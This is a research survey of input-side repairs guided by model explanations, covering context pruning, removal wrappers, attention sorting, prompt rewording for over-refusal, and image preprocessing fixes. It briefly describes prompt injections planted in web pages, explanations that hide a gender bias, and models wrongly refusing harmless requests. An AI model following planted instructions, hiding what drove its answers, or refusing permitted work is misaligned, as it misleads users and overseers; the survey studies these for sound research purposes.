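Pruning a text to the sentences behind a wrong answer can lead a model to the right one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of failure. A model may use the right sentences but misinterpret them because of irrelevant text, and removing that text can help. Or it may rely on the wrong sentences, which pruning will then keep. When Llama-3-70B was asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, it named Steven Wilson, and ContextCite gave the highest scores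 to the passages about his album and his work with the band. If a model had named another musician because of a passage about that person, ContextCite would have kept that passage and might have deleted the ones about Wilson.

This problem is worst with prompt injections, where an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document and the model follows it. In tests on several such attacks, ContextCite ranked the planted sentence first more than 95% of the time. Pruning to the top-ranked sentences would therefore keep the attack and delete most of the legitimate text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead suggest flagging those sentences for a person to inspect. A high score means only that a sentence influenced the answer, so an engineer needs other information to decide whether to keep or delete it.

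Deletion can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

### Deleting what the model's explanation leaves out

Many models can explain their answers in words, and a repair can use those explanations instead of measured influence, but they may omit things that affected the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman,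 in 70%. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason.

Luo and colleagues' removal wrapper deletes such unacknowledged influences. A second language model lists the separate pieces of information in the question, called concepts, and deletes those that the explanation doesn't credit. The first model then answers the shortened question without seeing the original or its earlier reply. The method needs only text outputs, so it would work with a commercial model, and nobody has to know the false cue in advance.

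The method was judged mainly by how well the explanations match each concept's actual influence on the answers. To measure that influence, the concept's value is changed and the shift in the distribution of answers is computed as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. In the nursing example, the share choosing the first candidate rose from 26% to 70% and the share choosing the second fell from 74% to 30%, so the distance is 0.44. These distances are then correlated with how often the explanations credit each concept.

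One test added a hint, such as a remark that the user likes a certain option, to factual multiple-choice questions. The hinted option was chosen at random, and the test used questions where the hint had changed the model's answer. The other test, BBQ, asks questions that invite social stereotypes about two people or groups. The table shows the correlations.

| Test | Model | No change | Instruction in the prompt | Deletion |
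|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hints | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Planted hints | Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| BBQ | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| BBQ | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| BBQ | Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

For the hint test, the instruction told the model to ignore the user's opinion, and for BBQ, it told the model to cite exactly the factors that influenced its answer. Deleting the hint worked much better than asking the model to ignore it. Much of this gain is nearly automatic, because a deleted hint can't influence the answer and the explanation doesn't need to mention it. The BBQ results are weaker evidence because the uncertainty ranges overlap for every model.

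A higher correlation doesn't mean that more answers are correct. Luo and colleagues don't report accuracy, though removing a randomly chosen hint probably improves it on average. In other tasks, the wrapper could delete a relevant fact that the explanation omitted. The paper includes no sham edit, such as deleting a randomly chosen concept, to show how much of the effect depends on the explanation.

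The wrapper also depends on the model explaining itself consistently. If explanations credit a concept in a share e of runs, two runs disagree about it with probability 2e(1 − e). This probability, averaged over concepts, was 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, 7.7% for Qwen3.5-27B and 6.2% for Gemma-4-12B. On BBQ, the wrapper reduced the number of strong but rarely credited influences from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 19 to 10 for Gemma, but the number rose from 15 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B. Each run with Qwen3.5-9B deleted a different set of concepts, so the questions varied and new rarely credited influences replaced the old ones. Splitting the shortened question into parts and having the model answer each separately reduced the number to 6.

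The method leaves a false cue in place if the explanation cites it as a reason. It can also leave in information related to what it removes. Suppose an explanation cites a degree from a women's college but not the candidate's gender. Deleting the gender would accomplish little, because the model could still infer it from the college. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they treat concepts as independent even though concepts are often related.

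### Moving the documents that receive attention

Attention sorting keeps all the text and moves the documents the model attends to most to the end of the prompt. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested it in 2023 on SynthWiki, a set of 990 questions about fictional people, so a model could not have learned the answers in training. One short biography contained the answer, and about 180 irrelevant ones filled the rest of a 30,000-token prompt. Documents near the end received more attention whatever their content, but at any position, the biography with the answer received much more attention than an irrelevant one.

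The method needs several rounds because the attention a document receives depends on its position as well as its relevance. Suppose a relevant document receives three times the attention of an irrelevant one in the same place, but the last place receives ten times the attention of the middle. A relevant document in the middle will rank below irrelevant ones at the end, so one sort will move it only part of the way to the end. It receives more attention in its new place, so the next sort moves it further. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried keeping only the documents that received the most attention, which helped somewhat after one sort but added little after several.

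*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, a 2026 paper produced mostly by an automated research system, tested whether correcting for position could replace the extra rounds of sorting. The correction estimates how much attention irrelevant documents receive at each position, then subtracts that amount from each document's attention score, or divides the score by it, before sorting. The table shows accuracy on 600 questions with prompts of about 28,000 tokens.

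| Model | Original order | One sort | One sort with correction | Five sorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8% | 47.2% | 55.8% | 70.7% |

The original finding held up. With the first model, one sort already moved the relevant document almost to the end, so further rounds could add little. The second model has a much stronger bias toward recent text. Correcting for that bias closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five, even though the correction's settings were tuned on the same test questions. Repeated sorting must therefore do more than offset this model's bias, but the experiment doesn't show what else it does.

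Both models date from 2023, and Peysakhovich and Lerer built SynthWiki for the method, so the test is weak evidence about current models or real documents. It also doesn't compare attention sorting with an order chosen without using attention, such as a search engine's ranking. In some models, attention may be a poor measure of which text matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it identified influential sentences almost as well as ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but did badly in Phi-3-mini.

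Later work also suggests that the end of the input may not always be the best place for relevant text. *Found in the middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models attend more to the beginning and end of their input, whatever those parts contain. *Attention Basin* (2026) describes AttnRank, a successor to attention sorting that uses a small calibration set to measure which positions a given model favors, then puts the most relevant documents or examples there. AttnRank measures each model once instead of repeatedly sorting each prompt, and it improved results on 10 models in tests that required combining facts or learning from examples.

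### Writing attributed words into the prompt

Attributions can also help choose text to add to a prompt. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduced AMPLIFY, which adds solved examples with keywords that an attribution method has marked as important. Computing attributions for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 took too much compute, and outsiders had no access to their gradients, so the researchers used GPT-2, a much smaller open model, as a proxy.

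They first collected examples that the large model had answered wrongly. From these, they chose the ones with the largest value of

p(wrong answer) − p(right answer)

where p is the proxy's probability, so the proxy was confidently wrong about them too. A gradient-based attribution then found the five words in each example that most supported the right answer. Each example in the prompt consisted of the question, a sentence naming these words as important clues, and the answer. The table shows average accuracy over seven tasks, including recognizing sarcasm and judging logical arguments.

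| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| With reasoning written by people | 58.0% | 62.9% |
| AMPLIFY, examples chosen at random | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| AMPLIFY, confidently wrong examples | 67.2% | 72.7% |

AMPLIFY raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points, but by only 1 to 3 with randomly chosen examples, so most of the improvement depended on which examples the prompt contained. Krishna and colleagues didn't test the selected examples without the keywords, so we can't tell how much the keywords added. Some of the tests were also very small. GPT-3.5's jump from 75.0% to 91.6% on the sarcasm task appears to be a difference of six questions out of 36, because all the scores on that task are multiples of one thirty-sixth.

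Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Self-AMPLIFY*, come closer to isolating the effect of the keywords. They compared AMPLIFY with ordinary prompts on two open models, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, using five datasets and the same two rules for choosing examples. AMPLIFY did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons and worse in three. The average gain was about 4.5 points for Mistral and 7.2 for Zephyr. The keywords, or the request to name some before answering, therefore seem to help on these models.

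The keywords may not need to explain anything about the model being repaired. AMPLIFY took them from BERT, a small and quite different model. Bhan and colleagues also took keywords from attributions computed on the models being repaired, Mistral and Zephyr. These beat the BERT keywords in 11 of 20 comparisons and lost in eight. In another version, the model received the right answer to each example and wrote a short justification for it. These justifications beat the BERT keywords in 14 of 20 comparisons. Neither paper tried random words from the question as a control or tested a model newer than early 2024. Current models often write out their reasoning without such examples, so AMPLIFY may help them less.

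### Rewording prompts that a model wrongly refuses

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the models also refuse some harmless ones that contain alarming words. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built a benchmark called XSB to study these errors. It contains 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, each labeled with the words that might cause a refusal. One safe prompt asks how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Many of the unsafe prompts are safe ones with minimal changes that make the request harmful but keep the same alarming word.

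Yuan and colleagues checked three attribution methods against these labels on Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP matched them with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76, and ablation, which masks one word at a time, with 0.71. Agreement is only indirect evidence that an attribution found the cause of a refusal, because the labels record which words people expected to cause refusals, and the model may have refused for another reason.

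In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a search program to rewrite instructions until they were harmless but likely to trigger refusals, which produced 582 test prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65% of them. In a request for a cake recipe, gradient-based attributions gave high weight to words such as "dangerous" and "explode" and little weight to the words that made the request harmless. When the researchers replaced the alarming words in several prompts with neutral ones, the model answered. A separate analysis found that the alarming words had their strongest influence in the first 15 layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model treats certain words as signs of harm whatever the context.

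The replacements support this conclusion for the prompts tested. But adding sensitive words was one of the search program's main ways to provoke refusals, so it's unsurprising that the attributions highlighted those words. The results don't establish how many wrongful refusals in ordinary use have this cause. XSB has a similar limitation, because its designers also built its prompts around alarming words.

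Yuan and colleagues used SHAP to find the suspect words and then tried two input changes. One adds an instruction to ignore those words, and the other has a language model reword the prompt while preserving its intent. The table shows how often four models complied.

| Model | Safe, unchanged | Safe, told to ignore | Safe, reworded | Unsafe, unchanged | Unsafe, told to ignore | Unsafe, reworded |
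|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 94.0% | 95.4% | 97.9% | 39.0% | 40.5% | 43.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.8% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.4% | 91.5% | 96.8% | 65.0% | 68.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6% | 93.0% | 98.7% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

On safe prompts, rewording helped every model more than the instruction did, much as deleting a hint worked better than telling the model to ignore it. Both changes also made every model comply with more unsafe prompts. This harm is hard to avoid because the same word can be a false cue in one prompt and good evidence of danger in another, and a system that could reliably distinguish the two would have little need for the repair.

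Rewording raised Llama-2-13B's compliance by 10.7 points on safe prompts and 3.5 on unsafe ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 7.1 and 1.5 points. Yuan and colleagues take these results as a sign that newer models balance helpfulness and safety better. But Llama-3.1-8B originally refused only 31.5% of the unsafe prompts, so it had fewer refusals to lose. The two models lost almost the same share of their original refusals of unsafe prompts, 4.9% for Llama-2-13B and 4.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. These losses amount to only about eight and four prompts, so chance could also explain part of the difference in points.

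Yuan and colleagues didn't test rewording without attribution. The language model that rewrote the prompts might have softened the alarming words even if SHAP hadn't identified them. They also didn't try rewording or ignoring randomly chosen words. The table therefore supports rewording as a way to reduce wrongful refusals, but it doesn't show that the attribution contributed.

Wu and colleagues tested two prompt changes that don't use attributions or reword the request. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on their harmless test prompts from 65% to 48%, but raised them from 14% to 21% on SGTest, an existing set of harmless prompts. An optimized safety prompt lowered refusals to 56% on the first set and left them unchanged on the second. Fine-tuning led to fewer wrongful refusals than either prompt change on both sets.

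Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals, and so does attention steering, a third repair that Yuan and colleagues tested. They describe their methods as needing no access to the model's parameters, which isn't true of these two. The two prompt changes can be used without access to the internals, and so can SHAP if the service returns probabilities or the engineer estimates them from repeated answers. None of the repair experiments used a proprietary model, so they don't show whether the gains would carry over to one.

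A model can also comply without giving a useful answer. Some safe prompts in XSB ask the model to translate an alarming sentence, and if that sentence is reworded, the model would translate something else. Others ask for facts about a dangerous substance, and an instruction to ignore its name could leave the model with nothing to describe. Yuan and colleagues measured how often the models complied after the repairs, but not whether the replies still answered the original prompts.

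They also tested the repairs only on single prompts. A second benchmark in the same paper contains 30 scenarios, such as a language lesson or a fantasy game, with 20 prompts each. Many of these prompts would be unsafe on their own but are harmless within the scenario. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models tested, fully complied with an average of only 70% of the first five prompts and 56% of all 20. In these conversations, the cue the model misses may be in an earlier message, and rewording the latest prompt would not restore it.

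## Case reports of preprocessing chosen after a diagnosis

Unlike the rewordings in the previous section, which differed from prompt to prompt, the preprocessing rules in this section are fixed, such as a blur, a crop or a new image size. The evidence for them comes from case reports, each about one model or a few related ones. A case report can show that a diagnosis led to a fix that worked at least once, but not how often that happens, because engineers rarely publish when an explanation doesn't lead to a fix. It also can't show that the explanation was necessary if trial and error might have led to the same fix. In several of these cases, the researchers also retrained the model, so their results don't show how the new preprocessing would affect a frozen model.

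### A defect detector that relied on fine-grained noise

Factories use anomaly detectors to find faulty products. Because defects are rare and varied, such a detector usually learns only from pictures of intact products and scores each new picture by how unusual it is. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which compares each picture pixel by pixel with stored training pictures. Its score is roughly the squared distance to the nearest one:

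score(x) ≈ minⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

Here x is the new picture and the uⱼ are the stored ones. The detector reports a defect if the score is above a threshold. Its F1 score averaged 0.92 across bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. F1 combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the detector reports, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation showed that most of the anomaly score came from pixels in the actual defects, but some came from the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues split the difference between two pictures into wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The patterns vₖ are perpendicular to one another and have length one, so the squared distance is a sum with one term per pattern:

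‖x − u‖² = Σₖ (vₖ · (x − u))²

The split leaves the detector's scores unchanged and shows how much each frequency contributes to them. The defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. Much of the background's contribution came from high frequencies, which captured harmless details such as toothbrush bristles, wood stripes and specks on pills.

This suggested that the detector might fail if the fine detail in its pictures changed. The original preprocessing shrank each photograph with nearest-neighbor resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest, leaving jagged noise. Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a method with antialiasing, which smooths the picture as it shrinks it. The pictures improved, but F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

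A rough calculation shows how cleaner pictures can hide defects. If the noise at some high frequency has variance σ² in both the new picture and the stored one, and is independent between them, it adds 2σ² on average to their squared distance. Antialiasing removes the noise from the new picture only, so the noise then adds only σ². Scores drop for both intact and defective products, but the threshold doesn't change, so some defective products now score below it.

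To fix the problem, Kauffmann and colleagues blurred every image with a Gaussian filter 11 pixels wide before passing it to the detector. The table shows F1 scores for three versions of D2Neighbors and for PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network.

| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
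| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Although the blur acts on the input, it isn't an input-side repair of a frozen model, because Kauffmann and colleagues added it before training and so blurred the stored pictures too. Blurring only the incoming pictures would probably repeat the original problem, since antialiasing is also a mild blur and was applied only after training. However, rebuilding D2Neighbors takes little compute because its training consists mainly of storing pictures. For PatchCore, only the store of reference features has to be rebuilt, and the pretrained network stays frozen.

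Going back to the old resizing would also have been a true input-side repair. It restores an F1 of 0.92 without any rebuilding, but it hides the model's reliance on noise, which could cause problems again with a new camera or another software update. Lowering the threshold might also recover some of the missed defects. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to correct the underlying model, because a downstream correction has to be repeated for every task that uses the model.

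The evidence for the diagnosis is fairly strong for a single case. If widespread faint noise is the problem, the new resizing should degrade a detector more when it gives more weight to small differences. The version with absolute differences, which gives them the most weight, lost 19 points, compared with 12 for squared differences and 8 for fourth powers. D2Neighbors' F1 also fell most for wood, where the noise covers the whole picture (0.93 to 0.67), and barely changed for pills (0.92 to 0.91).

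The evidence for the remedy is less complete. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the change in resizing rather than observing it in a factory, and they kept only the five of 15 product types on which D2Neighbors had worked well. They also did not compare the blur with a sham edit, such as a filter that removes some other band of frequencies. PatchCore with the blur did better than it originally had even under the old resizing, so the blur may help for reasons other than the change in noise. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that PatchCore's pretrained network processes blurred pictures more cleanly.

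### Printed text in photographs and X-rays

For CLIP, the same paper corrects a false cue inside the model instead. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's internal features to distinguish eight kinds of truck. They examined those features with BiLRP, which divides the similarity a model computes between two pictures among pairs of regions, one from each picture. Two photographs of garbage trucks had similar features partly because both had a text logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers added such a logo to every test picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55% of the errors were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks.

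To fix this, they removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Removing five of them brought accuracy on the pictures with logos back to 85.0% and left accuracy on the originals at 85.2%. Removing 20 lowered both to 81.2%. An input-side repair would have to find and cover the logo in each picture, whereas this edit works wherever the text appears. But it would probably reduce accuracy on tasks that depend on reading, such as identifying shops by their signs.

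Text caused a more serious problem in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used its features to build a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They combined X-rays from two sources, as researchers might have done early in the pandemic. The larger collection came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and predated COVID-19, while the smaller one, hosted on GitHub, was gathered from many places and included both positive and negative cases.

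The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall and classified every NIH image correctly, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative images from GitHub. That rate is ten mistakes in only 25 images, so its margin of error is about 19 percentage points. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated positive X-rays as similar because of the annotations printed on them. A separate analysis found that the classifier treated marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub images did not have the same marks as the NIH images, which may be why the classifier often mistook them for positives.

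*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a melanoma-detection network approved as a medical device in Europe. Surgeons' ink marks on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles, which led to more false alarms.

Kauffmann and colleagues report no remedy for PubMedCLIP. Covering all printed text before the classifier receives an X-ray might cause new errors on NIH images, because their corner marks are a false cue that currently pushes the classifier toward the correct answer. Without them, it might make the same mistakes that it makes on the negative images from GitHub. The three-cue toy classifier had the same problem, since removing one false cue left another unopposed.

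Cropping X-rays to the lungs would also remove marks in the corners, with the same risk. The crop would have to be fairly tight, since the annotations survived the center crop already in the preprocessing. If software instead traced the lungs and blacked out everything else, the outline would become one of the most prominent features in the image, and it could reveal something about the disease, the hospital or the tracing software.

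### When preprocessing creates the cue

Brain scans provide evidence that such an outline can matter. Researchers often skull-strip magnetic resonance images (MRI), using software to remove everything outside the brain. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects networks that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from people without the disease, using 990 scans from each group, matched by age and sex.

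They trained the same small network on eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four without. Each set had one version in normal shades of grey and three in pure black and white, made with different brightness thresholds. Thresholding removes the contrast between grey and white matter but preserves shapes. The table shows average accuracy on new patients.

| Version of the scan | With skull | Skull-stripped |
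|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 63% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten points on ordinary scans. Removing nearly all the texture from the stripped scans then lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points, so the networks could do almost as well from shape alone. They seemed to rely on shape, since layer-wise relevance propagation heat maps showed most of the relevance along the edge of the brain, where stripping creates a sharp boundary against the black background. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping introduced a shortcut.

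The networks clearly relied on shape, but the shape may not be a false cue. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline contains real evidence of the disease. The high-threshold scans with the skull also reached 78.0%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making shrinkage easy to see, by whatever method. The outline would be a false cue if it also reflected something irrelevant, such as how the stripping software handles scans from different machines. One test would be to strip the same scans with different software and see whether the networks' answers change.

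Tinauer and colleagues also trained a separate network for each version, so their results don't show what happens if a hospital adds skull-stripping to a frozen network trained on whole heads. Stripped scans would be out-of-distribution for that network, so its accuracy could fall. The experiment does give engineers a reason to recompute the explanation after changing the preprocessing, because a heat map that no longer highlights the skull may highlight an edge that skull-stripping created.

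### Blind spots caused by padding

A network can also fail because of how it handles the borders of an image. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one frame of a driving video and missed it in the next. The frames differed mainly by a small vertical shift as the car moved forward.

The detector is a convolutional network, which slides small filters, here three pixels wide, across an image. At the border, part of the filter extends past the edge, and the network fills the gap with zeros, which is called zero padding. To see its effect, Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the network's internal feature maps over many road scenes. The averages showed straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes. They then gave the network an all-zero input, so that any pattern in the maps had to come from the network itself.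 The maps were uniform in the first layer. In the second, they differed only in a border one pixel wide, and in later layers the lines multiplied and spread inward.

By the 11th layer, which the detector uses to find small objects, the lines had created a band near the top of the image where the detector was biased toward predicting "background". Alsallakh and colleagues tested this by moving a traffic light through many positions, and the detector missed it in exactly that band. In one real scene, a clearly visible light in the band scored only 7%, but it scored high once they shifted the image up or down.

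The shift works on a frozen model, so it counts as an input-side repair. Alsallakh and colleagues used it to confirm their diagnosis, and it is good evidence that the diagnosis was correct, but their accuracy figures are for other changes. On its own, the shift would be a poor permanent fix because the band stays in the same place in the image and would now cover a different part of the road scene. A system could run the detector on both the original and shifted images and combine the results, but this would double the computation and might add false detections.

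One of those changes is to the size of the input. Many networks shrink their feature maps by moving a three-pixel filter two pixels at a time. With n positions, the filter covers 2n + 1 pixels, which is always an odd number. An image 224 pixels wide becomes 226 wide with one column of zeros on each side, so one column is left over. The filter uses the zeros on the left but never reaches those on the right. An image 225 pixels wide becomes 227 wide, and the filter covers it exactly. For this to hold through five shrinking layers, the width and height must each be

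h = 32a + 1

for some whole number a. A width of 225 satisfies this rule, and the map then shrinks from 225 to 113, 57, 29, 15 and finally 8.

Alsallakh and colleagues added one row and one column to ImageNet pictures, bringing them to 225 by 225 pixels, and retrained five image classifiers at that size. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, although the pictures contained no new information. Networks trained at 224 pixels had developed lopsided filters, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra row and column would help such a network without retraining. The gains also aren't evidence about missed traffic lights, because the five networks were general image classifiers.

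Replacing the zeros with mirror images of the values next to the border let the traffic-light detector find lights inside its old blind spot. This is not an input-side repair, because the padding takes place in every layer of the network. Retraining the detector with mirror padding then raised its average precision from 49.6% to 57%. Average precision is a standard measure of detection quality, and here a detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. Retraining contributed to this gain, so the gain can't be credited to the new padding alone.

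### Forecasts at unfamiliar sampling rates

Forecasting models can be sensitive to time scale, much as image models are to spatial scale. A time-series foundation model learns from a large, varied collection of measurements and then forecasts series it has never seen. A daily cycle spans 24 values in hourly data but 96 in data recorded every 15 minutes, so the same pattern can give the model quite different input.

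Graf, Ortner and colleagues (2026), in *FlowState*, tested this on energy data recorded every 15 minutes. They resampled the data to nine intervals, from 15 to 135 minutes, and asked four models to predict the next 480 values. Their model, FlowState, had the lowest error at most intervals, and its lead was particularly large at uncommon ones. Some of the other models caught up only at common intervals such as 15, 30 and 60 minutes, which they had probably encountered in training. The paper gives each model's error relative to FlowState's, so it doesn't show how much any model's accuracy fell. Absolute errors would be hard to compare across intervals anyway, since 480 values cover five days at the shortest interval and 45 days at the longest.

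FlowState avoids much of the problem by adjusting its internal clock. It multiplies its time step by

s = 24 / (number of values per cycle)

so 15-minute data with a daily cycle gets a factor of 0.25. A small version of FlowState without this mechanism had an error of 0.799 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.725 with it. A simple forecast that repeats the last cycle scores 1.

An engineer who can't change the model can resample the series instead, and for some models the two approaches are mathematically the same. *Aurora-X* (2026) proves this for models that multiply each short stretch of input x by a weight matrix W. If the matrix D resamples x to the length the model expects, then

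W(Dx) = (WD)x

Resampling the input therefore has exactly the same effect as replacing the weights W with WD. A customer of a closed model can only resample the input, and must then convert the forecast back to the original interval.

Explanations could in principle suggest how to resample. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, traced some forecasting errors to the way models group consecutive values into patches. They compared two versions of Chronos-Bolt, one with patches of 1 value and the other with patches of 16. The version with large patches missed fast oscillations and attended overwhelmingly to patches with slow oscillations. They also found that cycles can become distorted when the patches don't line up with them.

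This diagnosis suggests a possible repair: stretching the input by interpolation. A daily cycle in hourly data has 24 values, which fill one and a half patches of 16. Stretching the cycle to 32 values would make it fill exactly two patches and would also slow the fast oscillations relative to the patch. Interpolation adds no information, but enlarging pixels didn't either, and it still helped vision-language models. Yu and colleagues note that a different sampling interval could change a model's bias toward slow patterns, though data usually arrive at a fixed interval. Their experiments compare models with different designs, so they don't show whether resampling the input of a frozen model would help.

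Several methods do transform the input of a frozen forecaster, but they choose the transformation without an explanation of the model:

- Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reverso*, use the frequencies in the data. If the main cycle is too long to fit into the model's input, they downsample the series.
- TATO, which *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) presents as a leading example, adapts the input to the model, for instance by changing how much history it includes or how it scales the values.
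- *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) selects among forecasts from several transformed versions of a series. It makes forecasts from earlier points in the recorded history and checks them against what happened next.

The last of these approaches, backtesting, would be a strong baseline for any repair based on an explanation. It directly measures which transformation improves the forecasts, and it needs only the model's outputs and the series' past. But the transformation that worked best on past data may stop working if the series changes. An explanation that correctly identified a mismatch between the patches and the cycle might help an engineer anticipate that failure, because it would show which changes in the data matter.

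## Tests of whether explanations find the real cause

An explanation can help an engineer anticipate future failures only if it identifies the real cause of the present one. The evidence so far is mixed. Grad-CAM missed most of the objects that disturbed the Octo robot. SHAP's results closely matched the words that people expected to trigger refusals, but this is only indirect evidence. A stronger test uses a model whose reasons researchers already know, or checks whether an explanation predicts what the model will do next.

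### Models that have to rely on a known feature

Planting a cue in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The test's designers had assumed that a correct heat map would highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same pictures and found that it could do well using either the animal or the background alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been correct.

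Their own test rules this out. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with coin flips, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and left the others unchanged. A model that ignores the alteration can beat 50% only by luck, so a model that scores above 95% must be using it. The share of the attribution that falls on the altered region F should then be close to 100%:

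Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on images altered in one of five ways: a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 networks passed 95% accuracy, and five attribution methods were tested on them. A correct map would put 100% of its total score in the altered region, but none of the methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%. The altered regions covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would put 40% there, and SHAP closed about half the gap between a random map and a correct one. An engineer usually acts on the strongest spot in a map rather than on the total, so the remaining 31% is not the share of repairs that would go wrong.

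The methods generally detected a watermark more easily than its absence. A network can use a missing watermark as evidence for the negative label, but LIME works by hiding regions, and hiding an empty corner doesn't add a watermark. An engineer could therefore get a misleading map when an answer depends on something missing. The COVID-19 classifier in the previous section may have had this kind of fault.

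SHAP gave watermarks a larger share of the attribution when they were more visible, and the other methods showed no consistent trend. This is a problem because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, people need explanations most for artifacts that are hard to see. An engineer who already suspects a watermark doesn't need a heat map and can add or remove the watermark and watch the output.

In another experiment, the bird still partly predicted the label. Suppose 60% of the original labels survive, so the bird alone supports at most 60% accuracy, while the network reaches 100% by using the alteration. The alteration raises accuracy from 50% to 100% on its own, and from 60% to 100% when added to the bird. Its average gain is 45 of the total 50 points, so it gets at least 90% of the credit under Shapley's rule. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but it followed this pattern only for watermarks.

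Attention did worse in a test on beer reviews. Zhou and colleagues gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received only 8.6% of the attention, so an engineer who deleted the most attended words would miss the cause. This may be partly because the network mixes information between neighboring words before it computes attention, so a high weight on "beer" could reflect information about the "the" before it.

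Zhou and colleagues recommend training a model that has to rely on a known feature, and checking that the planned method highlights that feature, before explaining the real model. A customer of a commercial model would have to run this test on an open model. The result applies only to the kind of feature tested, since a method that finds watermarks may miss a change in hue.

### A heat map from before the model changed

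An explanation can also be out of date. *Learn to Rank*, the source of the white-circle experiment at the start, uses a separate network, the explainer, to produce a heat map from an image and a class in one step. The researchers trained the explainer on an unaltered classifier to rank regions so that covering the highest-ranked ones would quickly lower the classifier's score and revealing them on a blank image would quickly raise it. They then tested the explainer on the classifier that had learned to associate white circles with sunglasses.

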